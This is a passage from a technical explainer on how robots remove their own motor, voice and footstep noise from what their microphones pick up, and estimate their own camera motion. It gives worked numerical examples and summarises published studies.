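Suppose that in some band the voice has a strength of 6 and the motor 4, and the two add, so the microphone reads 10. With α at 1 and a correct template, the gain is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6 and the output is 6, the strength of the voice. If the template gives 3 instead, the gain is 0.7 and the output is 7, so a quarter of the noise gets through. Raising α to 2 guards against such errors, but with the same template the formula gives 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. This is below the floor of 0.5, so the gain is set to 0.5 and the output is 5, which means some of the voice is lost.

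The floor is needed because noise fluctuates. Suppose that in a pause between words the microphone reads 3, 5 and 4 while the template stays at 4. With α at 1 and no floor, the outputs are 0, 1 and 0. Listeners hear these isolated blips as tones switching on and off, which engineers call musical noise. With a floor of 0.5 times the reading, the outputs are 1.5, 2.5 and 2, which is a quieter copy of the original noise and more pleasant to hear.

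Ince and colleagues measured the effect of these settings on a robot head that turned through 140 degrees at up to 200 degrees per second. They mixed the noise with clean speech and scored the result on PESQ, an automatic estimate of how listeners would rate the sound, on a scale from −0.5 to 4.5. The noisy speech scored 0.36. Subtracting the average noise of the turn raised the score to 2.68. When they subtracted more, in proportion to the noise's standard deviation and with no floor, the score fell to between 0.26 and 0.35. The PR2's gripper software also subtracts an extra standard deviation, but people don't listen to its output.

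Strong subtraction works better for tasks such as locating sounds, which relies on their onsets, the moments when they begin. With α at 4 and β at 0.5, the subtraction removed 76% of the energy in the noise onsets and about 15% of the energy in the voice onsets. For speech recognition, where any damage to the voice leads to missed words, Ince and colleagues recommend milder settings.

### How much speech recognition improved

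In the ASIMO test, the robot turned its head at random while its arms made random grasping movements. The researchers added the recorded noise to 216 Japanese words, cleaned the mixture with template subtraction, and gave the result to a speech recogniser. The subtraction raised the share of correctly recognised words by up to 10% at realistic noise levels, and it helped considerably with 33 of the 35 noise samples.

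The test movements followed the training movements closely, with slightly shifted end points, so the database usually held something similar. Recognition was still worse than with an ideal template. The search always returns the nearest stored state, even when none is close, and Ince and colleagues attribute most of the errors to these missing templates. Leaving out acceleration made the search faster and changed the results by less than half a point.

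The 2010 system combined template subtraction with a microphone array and two further steps. One was to add faint white noise to the cleaned signal, which covered the artefacts of subtraction with a kind of noise that the recogniser had been trained on. Head movements were about 8 decibels louder than arm movements, so the software added more white noise whenever the joint sensors showed that the head was turning.

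The other step was a mask based on a comparison between two cleaned versions of the same sound. The microphone array cannot remove motor noise that arrives from the speaker's direction, whereas template subtraction can but sometimes uses the wrong template. When the two versions agree, both are probably right. With A and B for their energies in one band, the software calculates

m = |A − B| / (A + B)

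If A is 6 and B is 5, m is about 0.09. If A is 9 and B is 1, m is 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.75, so the recogniser ignores that band at that moment.

The researchers tested the system on 236 words from eight speakers, using eight microphones on the robot's head. At realistic noise levels the full system recognised on average 15% more words correctly during arm movements and 18% more during head movements than a single-microphone recogniser trained on the same noise. The adaptive white noise contributed up to 20% and the masks up to another 10%. Because the researchers mixed the speech and noise on a computer, the speaker was always directly in front of the microphones. The test therefore leaves out the change in the speaker's direction when a real head turns.

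Reported gains are larger for systems that choose a method to suit the movement. *A hybrid framework for ego noise cancellation of a robot* (Ince, Nakadai and colleagues, 2010) reports gains of up to 50% for arm and leg noise and up to 25% for very strong head noise, compared with a single microphone. *Whole body motion noise cancellation of a robot* (Ince, Nakadai and colleagues, 2011) reports gains of up to 50 points. Both systems include a microphone array, so only part of the gain can come from predicting the noise.

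### Learning new templates

Like the PR2's table, a fixed database of noise templates goes out of date as the robot's parts change. In *Incremental learning for ego noise estimation of a robot* (2011), Ince, Nakadai and colleagues let the robot add and update templates as it works. The database became smaller, and the system beat conventional single-microphone noise estimation on sound quality and word recognition.

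A robot that learns noise templates while in use runs the same risk as the whisker filter. If someone is talking while the robot stores a template, the template will include their voice, and the software will later subtract a little of that voice whenever the arm passes through the same position. The robot therefore has to determine that nobody is speaking before it learns, and it has to do this over the noise of its motors.

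### Dictionaries of noise

A template is a whole spectrum, stored for one joint state. A dictionary stores smaller building blocks, which the software mixes in different amounts to produce many spectra. The usual method for finding the blocks is non-negative matrix factorisation. It starts with a spectrogram, a table with a row for each frequency band and a column for each moment, and approximates it as the product of two smaller tables:

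Y ≈ H × U

Each column of H is a spectral pattern, such as the whine of a motor. The weights in U give the strength of each pattern at each moment. No number in either table may be negative, so patterns can add up but not cancel each other, which is roughly how sounds behave.

Suppose a robot's noise has two patterns over three frequency bands, a whine (4, 0, 1) and a rattle (1, 2, 0). When the whine has a weight of 2 and the rattle a weight of 1, the noise is (9, 2, 2). If someone speaks at that moment and their voice is (1, 2, 0), the same pattern as the rattle, the microphone reads (10, 4, 2). Software that uses only the sound will fit this exactly as a whine of 2 and a rattle of 2, and remove the voice with the noise.

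Joint sensors can prevent this. If the rattle had a weight of about 1 whenever the arm was in a similar state, a sudden 2 is suspicious. Schmidt, Brendel and colleagues (2020), in *Motor data-regularized nonnegative matrix factorization for ego-noise suppression*, add a penalty that favours similar weights for similar physical states. A common form of such a penalty is

cost = misfit + λ × Σ sᵢⱼ (uᵢ − uⱼ)²

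where uᵢ and uⱼ are the weights at two moments, sᵢⱼ is high when the joints were in similar states at those moments, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. In the example, take a single earlier moment with the same joint state (s = 1) and a rattle of 1, hold the whine at 2, and measure the misfit in squared differences. With λ at 5, the best weight for the rattle is 1.5, so half the voice survives. With λ at 45, it is 1.1, and nine tenths of the voice survives. But if the gear really did rattle twice as loudly, the same setting would leave nine tenths of the extra rattle in the recording.

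Schmidt and colleagues found that their method, which uses motor data, outperformed the same approach without it across a wide variety of movements. Schmidt and Kellermann (2021) extended the method to several microphones in *Multichannel nonnegative matrix factorization with motor data-regularized activations for robust ego-noise suppression*.

Earlier work by the same group used motor data differently. In *Ego-Noise Reduction Using a Motor Data-Guided Multichannel Dictionary*, a classifier uses the current joint state to select the relevant dictionary entries, and the software searches only those. This cut computation by a third with at least equal noise reduction, and it gave significantly better results when the head carrying the microphones was moving. Such dictionaries can be slow to use. In *Phase-Optimized K-SVD for Signal Extraction from Underdetermined Multichannel Sparse Mixtures*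 (2014), a dictionary that also captured the timing differences between four microphones needed 0.59 seconds of computing per second of sound, against 0.01 for ordinary factorisation. However, with a NAO humanoid waving its arm, a speech recogniser recognised 83% of the keywords after the slower method, compared with 51% after ordinary factorisation and 44% in the raw sound.

Schmidt, Löllmann and Kellermann (2018), in *A novel ego-noise suppression algorithm for acoustic signal enhancement in autonomous systems*, used motor data to predict the pitch of the noise. If a motor's noise has a fundamental of 50 hertz, it also has overtones at 100, 150 and so on. When the motor speeds up by a fifth, these tones move to 60, 120 and 180. A sound-only dictionary needs separate entries for the two speeds, while motor data show where the tones will be. The method beat a comparable one that had a larger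 dictionary but no motor data.

All these methods use measured motor data. Schmidt (2023), in *Multimodal Dictionary-based Ego-Noise Suppression for Acoustic Self-Awareness of Autonomous Systems*, defines motor data as angle information from sensors in the joints and motors. The readings must be synchronised with the sound, and *Partially Adaptive Multichannel Joint Reduction of Ego-noise and Environmental Noise* (2023) cautions that such data may not be readily available. The 2026 work on legged robots replaces factorisation with a neural network, on the grounds that a sum of a few patterns cannot reproduce complex sounds well when they overlap with abrupt, broadband noise such as footsteps.

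### Telling the recogniser that the motor is on

Engineers can give the speech recogniser the noisy sound along with information about the motors, instead of cleaning the sound first. *Augmenting Bottleneck Features of Deep Neural Network Employing Motor State* tested this on the robot JIBO, using a single flag that is on only when the robot moves its head or body. The researchers mixed JIBO's noise with English sentences at four noise levels and measured the share of phonemes (speech sounds) that the recogniser got wrong.

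With the motors on, the error rate was 28.8% without the flag and 28.2% with it. It fell to 25.8% when a second network first combined the flag and the sound into a compact set of features. Most of that improvement may have little to do with the motors, because the error rate fell about as much, from 28.8% to 25.5%, when only the fan was running. The comparison also did not include a second network without the flag. The study does not specify whether the flag comes from the controller or from a sensor.

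### The robot's own voice

A robot that talks while it listens hears itself. Switching off its microphones while it speaks would solve this, but then people could not interrupt it, as they do each other. The robot's voice is easier to predict than its motor noise because the software already has the exact waveform it sends to the loudspeaker. It still has to learn how the loudspeaker, the robot's body and the room change the sound on its way to the microphone.

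An echo canceller learns how the robot's voice reaches the microphone by using an adaptive filter similar to the whisker's, often trained with a version of the least-mean-squares rule. The filter's input is the loudspeaker waveform. Suppose the direct sound reaches the microphone at half strength and a reflection arrives one sample later at a fifth of its original strength. If the last two samples sent to the loudspeaker were 4 and then 10, the predicted echo is 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.8. If the microphone reads 7.8, the remaining 2 comes from somebody else. Real rooms reflect sound for much longer. At 16,000 samples per second, a filter that covers 200 milliseconds needs 3,200 weights, compared with 40 for the whisker.

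When a person interrupts the robot, their speech disturbs the echo canceller's filter, just as touch disturbed the whisker's filter. Echo cancellers therefore usually stop adapting while both are talking, as Bellabot's filters did during contacts.

Some of the echo always gets through, partly because small loudspeakers distort at high volume and a linear filter cannot predict distortion. A second stage can suppress what is left, but it may also suppress the person's voice. According to *Building for speech*, ego-noise reduction in general removes some of the user's words, so both the noise and its removal make recognition worse. *Spectral oversubtraction* (2024) proposes a neural network that repairs a person's interruption after an earlier filter has removed too much of their voice along with the robot's speech. The researchers planned to test it on the humanoid robot Pepper.

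Full-duplex speech models, which listen and talk at the same time, still face the problem of echo. Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, handles the user's audio and its own speech as two parallel streams, but on a robot the user's stream comes from a microphone that also picks up the loudspeaker. Either an echo canceller has to remove the robot's voice from that stream first, or the model has to learn from recordings that contain echo.

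The waveform sent to the loudspeaker is a command, so an echo canceller uses an efference copy in the strict sense. If someone plays a recording of the robot's voice from a phone while the robot is silent, the canceller removes nothing, and the recogniser processes the recording as someone else's speech. If someone unplugs the loudspeaker while the robot is talking, the canceller subtracts an echo that isn't there, which adds a faint, inverted copy of the robot's speech to the microphone signal until the filter adapts.

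### Moving the arm by hand

If the motors are off and someone swings the robot's arm through one of its usual gestures while another person is talking, the gears may make some noise, but the motors make none.

Nishimura's system has no motion command, so it selects no gesture template and leaves the voice alone. Ince's system reads the joint sensors, finds the state in its database and subtracts the noise that the motor would have made. In the band from the earlier example, the voice has a strength of 6 and the microphone now reads 6 because the motor is silent, but the template still predicts a noise of 4. The gain would be 1 − 4/6, or about 0.33, so the floor of 0.5 applies and the output is 3, half the strength of the voice.

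This is the opposite of the result for the turning head, where the gyroscope predicted better than the command. Here the command predicts better because motor noise depends on whether the motor is running, and relying on the measurement is misleading.

The dictionaries fall in between because they still use the sound. When joint data only select the entries and the motor is silent, those entries have little to match except the voice. A penalty on the weights does more harm because it pulls them towards the values they had when the motor was running.

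If the arm moves without the expected motor noise, that is evidence that something else moved it. In Ince's formula, 1 − D/X is negative in any band where the template predicts more noise than the microphone picks up in total. Negative values in most bands at once could be used to detect that the motors were off, but the floor discards this information by replacing every negative value with β. A later section describes researchers who do have robots predict their own noise in order to study agency.

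## Hearing: removing the robot's noise without motor data

Noise templates work only if a robot makes the same noise each time it makes the same movement. In *Semi-Blind Infinite Non-negative Matrix Factorization for Ego-motion Noise Suppression*, Tezuka, Yoshida and Nakadai doubt that real robots do. They tried Ince's template method on the arm of a humanoid called Hearbo. When they tested it on the same noise they had used to build the database, more templates generally helped, up to 8,431. With fresh recordings, the best database held between 8 and 45 templates in four tests out of five, which suggests that the larger databases had stored details that did not recur.

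Motor data can also be hard to get. The team's second robot, the small humanoid Robovie-W, accepts joint commands but does not report joint angles, so Ince's method could not run on it. A template for each command, as in Nishimura's system, would still have been possible. For these reasons, and because joint readings must be synchronized with the sound, many engineers work from sound alone.

### Fixing the robot's half of the dictionary

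Matrix factorisation can split a recording into a few spectral patterns, but without joint data nothing shows which patterns belong to the robot and which to a talker. Tezuka and colleagues assign the patterns to the robot or the talker in advance.

1. The robot moves while nobody speaks, and the software factorises the recording. It starts with more patterns than it needs and drives the strength of the superfluous ones to zero. This left seven patterns for Hearbo and five for Robovie-W.
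2. When the robot is listening, the software keeps these patterns fixed and estimates only how strong each one is at each moment. It may add new patterns for any sound that the fixed ones cannot explain.
3. It rebuilds the speech from the new patterns alone.

The method is "semi-blind" because the software is given the robot's patterns and has to find the others. Take the whine (4, 0, 1) and the rattle (1, 2, 0) from the earlier example, and add a voice of (0, 1, 5). If the whine has a weight of 2 and the rattle a weight of 1, the microphone reads (9, 3, 7). The robot's patterns alone could produce the 7 in the third band only if the whine had a weight of 7, but then the first band would read at least 28, so the software needs another pattern for the voice. If the voice had the same pattern as the rattle, the software would remove it along with the rattle.

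To test this, the researchers trained the software on five joints of Hearbo's right arm moving one at a time. They then played speech from 1.2 metres away while one to five of those joints moved at once. Factorisation improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 3.5 to 6.3 decibels, compared with −0.8 to 3.2 for templates, even when the template method used whichever database size scored best. The scores are approximate because there was no clean recording of the speech to compare with. Nakadai, Tezuka and Yoshida (2017), in *Ego-Noise Suppression for Robots Based on Semi-Blind Infinite Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, later reported that factorisation also gave better speech recognition than templates.

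The rebuilt speech also lacked the room's background noise, which the researchers had not set out to remove. Tezuka and colleagues explain that the training recordings contained that noise, so some of the patterns learned as robot noise were actually room noise.

### Microphones next to the noise

A sensor close to the noise source can replace joint data. According to Tezuka and colleagues, the humanoid SIG had microphones inside and outside its shell, and its software located sounds only while the internal noise was low. In 2009, Even, Sawada and colleagues used sensors inside a robot's body to estimate internal and external noise separately, then cancelled both (*Semi-blind suppression of internal noise for hands-free robot spoken dialog system*). The drone in *Speech enhancement using ego-noise references with a microphone array* (2022) carried microphones next to its rotors. Using their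 recordings as prior knowledge about the noise made speech clearer than a standard filter did, even when that filter also had the rotor microphones.

The extra sensor serves the same purpose as the command copy did for the whisker, and its reference signal likewise must not contain the sound that the robot is supposed to keep. Lagacé, Ferland and Grondin (2023), in *Ego-noise reduction of a mobile robot using noise spatial covariance matrix learning*, note that meeting this condition depends on how the robot is built, so the approach does not transfer easily from one robot to another.

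### Filtering out the motors' direction

A robot's microphones and motors move together, so the motor noise reaches the microphones from much the same places wherever the robot goes. Suppose a motor's noise is twice as strong at the first microphone as at the second, while a distant talker is equally loud at both. If the voice has a strength of 3 and the motor noise has a strength of 4 at the second microphone, the readings are 3 + 8 = 11 and 3 + 4 = 7. Doubling the second reading and subtracting the first gives 14 − 11 = 3, which is the voice. This cancels the motor noise however loud it gets, because the ratio of its strengths at the two microphones stays the same.

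The minimum variance distortionless response filter generalises this to many microphones. It chooses the weights that make the noise in the output as weak as possible while letting the wanted sound through unchanged. Lagacé and colleagues compute the weights for each frequency band as

w = [Φ_B⁻¹ Φ_X / Tr(Φ_B⁻¹ Φ_X)] u

and the output as

Y = wᴴ X

X holds the readings of all the microphones. Φ_X is a table of the average products of every pair of readings, showing how a sound's strength and timing differ between microphones. Φ_B is the same table for the robot's noise alone, and multiplying by its inverse turns down the combinations of microphones in which that noise is strong. Tr, the sum of a table's diagonal, sets the scale, and u selects one microphone as the reference. The last formula adds up the readings, each multiplied by its weight.

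Ideally, the second table would describe the voice alone, but the software has no recording of just the voice, so it uses the total sound instead. If there is no outside sound and the noise table is exact, the two tables are equal and cancel. With 16 microphones, the output is then the reference microphone's signal at a sixteenth of its amplitude, or 24 decibels quieter.

To build the noise tables, Lagacé and colleagues recorded 90 seconds of a small wheeled robot driving around, cut the recording into half-second pieces, and stored a compressed table for each. In use, the software computes a table from the latest half second of sound and picks the closest stored table. This is Ince's template search, but it matches sound instead of joint angles.

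They tested the filter in three rooms, mixing recordings of the moving robot with speech from a loudspeaker one to three metres away. The filter raised the signal-to-noise ratio by about 10 to 11 decibels. In the large room, a speech recogniser got 90.3% of words wrong with the raw sound, 35.5% after filtering, and 14.9% with the voice alone. The filter did worse on very weak sounds, at around −5 to −10 decibels. It also made door slams harder to detect, although the detector did badly on these even without any robot noise.

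### Separate models for the robot and the room

A noise model that engineers train in advance fits the robot but not the next room. A model that adapts to everything it picks up fits neither very well, as the experiments in *Partially Adaptive Multichannel Joint Reduction of Ego-noise and Environmental Noise* found. Its method gives each its own model. The robot's patterns and their spread across the microphones stay fixed after training, and only their strengths vary. For the room's noise, the software estimates everything afresh, while a neural network trained on clean speech models the voice. With a single microphone, the final step would be

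cleaned reading = X × S / (S + E + B)

where S, E and B are the estimated powers of the speech, the robot and the room. If these are 5, 3 and 2, the software keeps half the reading.

The researchers recorded a NAO humanoid moving its right arm, using four microphones on its head. With only the robot's noise present, the fully adaptive model had the worst sound quality and the most word errors. When they added room noise as loud as the speech, the mixed model beat both the fixed and fully adaptive ones. The test movements ran at different speeds from the training movements, so the noise patterns learned from the robot still worked under at least that change.

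### Rotors

Drones are an extreme case. Wu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Egonoise Resilient Source Localization and Speech Enhancement for Drones*, tested signal-to-noise ratios as low as −30 decibels, where the noise has a thousand times the power of the speech. Their combination of a six-microphone filter and a neural network beat four other methods.

Rotor noise has a regular structure. The recordings in *An embedded multichannel sound acquisition system for drone audition* (2021) contain several sets of overtones, probably because the four motors turn at slightly different speeds. The pitches hold steady while the drone hovers and shift when it moves. In *Monaural speech enhancement on drone via Adapter based transfer learning* (2024), Chen, Bi and colleagues used this regularity to train a system with little data. They kept a neural network that already removed ordinary noise from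 speech unchanged, and trained only a small added module on drone noise.

### Learning a walking robot's footsteps

Legged robots lack that regularity because their footsteps are abrupt and change with the floor. Koki Shoda and colleagues at the University of Tokyo addressed this problem in September 2026 in *Open-Set Ego-Noise Separation for Legged-Robot Audition*. They had in mind security patrols, where a robot should pick up screams, sirens and sounds that nobody listed beforehand. Their software therefore learns what to remove and is meant to keep everything else.

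It first has to find examples of the robot's noise, without anyone preparing a quiet building or labelling recordings.

1. The robot walks around the area it will patrol, and the software cuts the recording into clips of a few seconds. Some contain only the robot, and others contain outside sounds too.
2. A pretrained audio model turns each clip into a list of numbers, such that clips that sound alike get similar lists.
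3. The software averages all the lists. The footsteps are in every clip while outside sounds come and go, so the average should lie close to the robot's own noise.
4. The tenth of the clips nearest the average get a score of 1, and the tenth furthest away get 0. The rest take their scores from the clips they most resemble.
5. The software keeps clips that score above 0.9, mixes them with sounds from a public collection, and trains a separator to recover the added sounds.

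The separator starts from SAM-Audio, a general-purpose model that extracts whatever sound a text prompt describes. Shoda and colleagues removed the text part, froze the rest, and trained small added layers. The same network trained from scratch did much worse. On the two-legged Unitree G1, with the robot's noise and the outside sound equally strong, a classifier identified the outside sound correctly 73% of the time after processing by the adapted network and 52% after processing by the one trained from scratch. On the four-legged Unitree Go1, the figures were 70% and 43%.

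The G1 took about two steps a second, and each step made a double impact because its feet have ankle joints. Its fan also made a steady noise. The Go1 made about seven impacts a second, along with motor noise. For the main test, the researchers adapted the software on recordings from a plaza and an atrium, then tested it in a lobby and a corridor of the same building, mixing the robot's noise with 256 sounds from 52 classes. The table gives the share of sounds that the classifier named correctly.

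| Signal-to-noise ratio | G1, raw | G1, separated | Go1, raw | Go1, separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 decibels | 23% | 43% | 11% | 34% |
| 0 decibels | 56% | 76% | 48% | 71% |
| 10 decibels | 79% | 86% | 70% | 86% |

Semi-blind factorisation, using the same selected clips, did slightly worse than no processing at 0 decibels on both robots. Noise removal helped less consistently with raising alarms. On the G1 at −5 decibels, the score for telling alarming sounds from ordinary ones fell from 0.79 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect. Screams and gunshots stand out well enough that removing noise helps less.

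Shoda and colleagues also played 14 sounds through a loudspeaker while an operator steered the Go1 with joysticks at a new site. The classifier correctly identified 6 from the raw recording, 9 after processing with the unadapted SAM-Audio, and 10 after processing with the adapted version. One extra sound out of 14 is weak evidence that adaptation helps in a new place, though the adapted version also scored higher on estimated sound quality.

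### Walking more quietly

Engineers can also reduce the noise at its source. In *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot*, Watanabe, Miki and colleagues (2025) trained Sony's robot dog aibo in simulation. Simulators model footstep sounds poorly, so the team penalised the speed at which the feet hit the ground instead. Training failed when they applied the full penalty from the start, in some attempts because the robot learned to stand still, so they let it learn to walk noisily first. The trained robot loosens its leg joints just before a foot lands and stiffens them again to carry its weight. In simulation, the average contact speed fell from 0.417 to 0.123 metres per second, which cuts the impact energy to less than a tenth. The real aibo walked more quietly than with Sony's own quiet mode, but it coped worst with slopes.

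Cao, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Acoustic Noise*, let the user trade speed for quiet. At a commanded 0.5 metres per second, their quietest setting on a Go1 averaged 64.8 decibels over three floors, compared with 72.6 for a standard learned controller and 79.0 for the manufacturer's. The robot's fan alone made about 55 decibels. Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QuietWalk*, trained a G1 with a penalty on the estimated force on its feet, which cut the average noise by about 7 decibels relative to ordinary training. The manufacturer's controller differed from theirs by about 4 decibels and was probably the quieter of the two. Floors and shoes made more difference than the choice of controller, as the same controller was almost 20 decibels louder in high heels on wood than in trainers on a yoga mat.

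None of these controllers predicts a sound. They shape the action so that less noise reaches the microphones.

### When another sound fits the description

The methods in this section, apart from quiet walking, identify the robot's noise by how it sounds or where it comes from, so they also remove any other sound that matches.

Shoda and colleagues tested one version of this problem by varying how many clips contained only the robot's noise and how often the other clips contained the same class of outside sound. When only a quarter of the clips were pure robot noise, a frequently recurring outside sound made the selection less accurate, but this problem nearly vanished with more pure clips. If 25 of 100 clips contain only footsteps and the other 75 also contain a ventilation hum, the average lies near "footsteps with hum", and the pure clips look like outliers. Similarly, if a guard walked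 beside the robot throughout the recording, the software would probably learn the guard's footsteps as the robot's own and later remove those of anyone who walked like the guard. The team recommends recording at varied times and places.

A second robot of the same model is harder to deal with, because its footsteps sound like the first one's. A separator that has learned a G1's walk would probably also remove the sound of another G1 coming down the corridor, which a patrol robot ought to notice. A direction filter should do better, unless the second robot is in the direction the first one's motor noise seems to come from. The robots in *Power in Numbers* (2024) find their way by emitting sounds and listening for one another's, and each has its own frequency so that it can tell the others' sounds from its own. This works because engineers choose the tones, which they can't do for gearbox noise.

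Some drone systems do not need to single out one machine's noise. *Normalise or condition?* (2026) describes a recogniser for spoken commands that was trained on the noise of one quadrotor and tested on that of another, so it had to cope with rotor noise in general.

This matters for agency because recognising a sound differs from predicting it. People can recognise their own voice in an old recording without any sense that they are speaking now. By contrast, the echo canceller from the previous section removes the robot's voice only while the robot is speaking. The separators here have no information about any action. At best they sort sounds by whether they come from the robot's body, which is closer to a sense of ownership than to a sense of agency, and they can fail at this when a second G1 is present.

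### Pushing a robot that only listens

Suppose someone switches off a wheeled robot's motors and rolls it across the room while another person talks. The motors are silent, but the wheels and gears still rumble. The table shows what should happen to this rumble, and to the noise of an identical robot driving past while the first stands still. The last column assumes a system that predicts noise only from the motor command.

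| Source of the sound | Learned sound patterns | Direction filter | Prediction from the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot drives itself | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Someone pushes the robot | Rumble removed | Rumble removed | Rumble kept |
| An identical robot drives past | Removed | Mostly kept | Kept |

The first two systems preserve the speaker's voice better than Ince's, which removes part of the voice when the joints move with the motors off. Factorisation fits the patterns to the sound, so a silent motor's patterns get a strength near zero and the voice stays largely intact.

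The same flexibility means that the software cannot distinguish a robot being pushed from one driving itself. It treats the rumble the same way in both cases, and the motor noise missing during a push is just a weaker pattern. If the motors receive a command but the wheels jam silently, the software's output does not change, because it never computed what the robot should have sounded like.

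## Vision: estimating the camera's motion and finding what else moved

When the robot in the first section turned its head, every point on the wall slid by the same 10 pixels. If the robot also drives across the room, near objects slide across the image faster than far ones. To predict how the robot's movement changes the image, the software needs to know how the camera turned, how it travelled and how far away everything is. A gyroscope measures the turning well, but the software often has to estimate the rest from the same images it is trying to correct.

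### How turning and travelling move the image

Put the origin at the centre of the image and let x count pixels to the right and y count pixels down. The point seen at (x, y) lies at a distance Z in front of the camera. The camera travels right, down and forwards at speeds Tx, Ty and Tz, and it tilts up, turns right and rolls clockwise at rates ωx, ωy and ωz. If the point itself stays still, its image moves right at speed u and down at speed v:

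u = (x Tz − f Tx)/Z + (xy/f) ωx − (f + x²/f) ωy + y ωz

v = (y Tz − f Ty)/Z + (f + y²/f) ωx − (xy/f) ωy − x ωz

Together these make up the motion-field equation. The focal length f is the distance from the lens to the image, measured in pixels.

Suppose f is 500 pixels and the camera takes 30 pictures a second. If the camera turns right at 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) per second, a point at the centre of the image moves left at 500 × 0.5 = 250 pixels per second, or about 8.3 pixels per picture, whatever its distance from the camera. A point 250 pixels from the centre moves faster, at 10.4 pixels per picture, because of the x²/f term.

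If the camera moves sideways at 1 metre per second without turning, a point 5 metres away moves at 500 × 1/5 = 100 pixels per second, or about 3.3 pixels per picture. A point 1 metre away moves 16.7 pixels per picture, and one 50 metres away moves a third of a pixel. Driving forwards makes the image expand. At the same speed, a point 100 pixels right of the centre and 5 metres away moves outwards by about 0.7 pixels per picture, and the point straight ahead does not move.

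The distance Z divides the speeds of travel but not the rates of turning, so a gyroscope reading is enough to predict how a turn moves the image, but predicting the effect of travel requires the distance to every point. Speed and distance appear only as a ratio. A camera moving at 2 metres per second past a point 10 metres away records the same 3.3 pixels of motion, so a single camera cannot distinguish a robot driving fast through a hall from one driving slowly through a scale model of it.

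### Visual odometry, step by step

Visual odometry solves the equation in reverse, estimating the camera's movement from the movement of the points. The rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed on Mars in 2004, were the first to use it on another planet. *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Maimone, Cheng and Matthies, 2007) describes how the software used a pair of cameras on each rover's mast.

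1. It looks for corners in the picture, such as the tip of a stone, that it can find again later. It keeps the strongest corner in each cell of a grid, so that these features are spread across the image.
2. It finds each feature in both the left and the right image and calculates its distance from the offset between them.
3. The rover drives up to 75 centimetres and takes a second pair of pictures. The software uses the turning of the wheels to predict where each feature should now appear, and searches around that spot.
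4. It drops features whose distances from the others have changed, because points on solid ground keep their spacing. Then it picks a few of the remaining features at random, for instance six, and calculates the movement that best explains them. It counts how many other features land within about half a pixel of where that movement would put them. After a fixed number of such draws, it keeps the movement with the highest count and discards the features that disagree.
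5. It calculates the final movement from the features that are left, giving more weight to those it has located more precisely.

Many systems choose the final movement by minimising the reprojection error. For each feature this is

e = z − h(l)

where z is the feature's observed position in the image and h(l) is the position it should have, given its location l in space and an assumed camera movement. Suppose a feature was straight ahead at 5 metres and now appears 10 pixels left of the centre. If the camera moved 8 centimetres to the right, the feature should appear 500 × 0.08/5 = 8 pixels left, which leaves an error of 2 pixels. A movement of 10 centimetres leaves no error. With a hundred features and some noise, no movement fits them all, so the software looks for the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.

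Step 4 assumes that most of the scene is still. Suppose 70 of 100 features lie on the ground and 30 on a passing vehicle. A random draw of six features comes entirely from the ground about 12% of the time (0.7⁶), so this will almost certainly happen at least once in 50 draws. The movement that fits the ground then gets about 70 votes, and the one that fits the vehicle gets about 30. The software cannot recognise ground, so it treats the largest group of features that move together as the stationary world.

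Visual odometry is accurate under good conditions. On Earth, Maimone and colleagues drove a test rover 2.45 metres over rocks, with its wheels slipping by as much as 85%. The position estimate from the wheels and inertial sensors was off by more than 10% of the distance after 1.4 metres, while the error of visual odometry stayed below 1%. But visual odometry was slow on the rovers' 20-megahertz processors, which took up to three minutes per update. Perseverance, which landed in 2021, has a dedicated image-processing chip. Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues (2023) report in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* that the rover drives nearly as fast with visual odometry as without it.

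### What feeds the prediction

In step 3, the software needed a rough estimate of the movement before it looked at the second pair of pictures. Most current systems build on this with a cycle of prediction and correction. A Kalman filter runs the cycle once for each new reading, while an optimiser solves for the last several moments together. Both methods weight each source by its precision. If the predicted movement is 10 centimetres, give or take 2, and the images give 13 centimetres, give or take 1, the images get four times the weight and the combined estimate is 12.4 centimetres.

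This resembles the forward model and comparator from the first section. In most robots, however, a motion measurement drives the prediction, although textbooks often call it the "control input".

**Inertial readings** are the usual choice for predicting the camera's motion between pictures. Visual-inertial odometry, which adds up accelerometer and gyroscope readings, is the standard method on consumer and inspection drones, according to *HDVIO2.0* (Cioffi, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, 2025). The predictions quickly become inaccurate. A constant accelerometer error of 0.1 metres per second squared shifts the estimated position by 5 centimetres after one second and by 5 metres after ten. The software has to use the images to correct this, and it also estimates the accelerometer's bias, an error that drifts slowly.

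**Encoders** do the same job on wheeled robots such as the Mars rovers. Legged robots can use the encoders in their joints, because the angles and speeds of the leg joints determine how fast the body is moving while a foot stands firmly on the ground. *Simultaneous Ground Reaction Force and State Estimation via Constrained Moving Horizon Estimation* (2024) combines this velocity estimate with visual odometry.

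Only a few systems use **motor commands** to predict the camera's motion. Nisar, Foehn and colleagues (2019) added them for drones in *VIMO*, noting that existing visual-inertial methods neither used the known motor inputs nor separated intended motion from the effect of outside forces.

The result of the pushed-robot test depends on the choice of input. The table shows the predicted movement in three situations, assuming the wheels roll freely when someone pushes the robot.

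| What feeds the prediction | The robot drives 1 metre | Someone pushes it 1 metre with the motors off | The wheels spin in sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial sensor | 1 m | 1 m | 0 m |
| Wheel encoders | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| Motor command | 1 m | 0 m | 1 m |

As with the turning head, only the command-based prediction differs between driving and being pushed. Whichever input the software uses, it then corrects its estimate towards the true movement using the images, as navigation requires. A robot with ordinary visual-inertial odometry therefore estimates the same ego-motion for a push and a drive that move it the same way, and everything it calculates from that estimate, including which objects in view are moving, will also be the same.

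### Removing the expected motion

Once the software has estimated the camera's movement, it can look for things that moved on their own. If the camera only turned, the simplest method is to shift, or warp, the previous picture by the amount the turn should have caused and subtract it from the current one. A wall cancels out, while a person who has walked on leaves one outline at the old position and another at the new. If the camera also travelled, each pixel needs its own shift, which depends on how far away that part of the scene is.

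Many recent systems therefore compare motions instead of brightness. They first measure the optical flow, which is how far each pixel's content has moved from one picture to the next. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DynOSeg*, calculate the flow that the camera's movement would cause in a motionless scene:

f_cam(p) = π(T · D(p) π⁻¹(p)) − p

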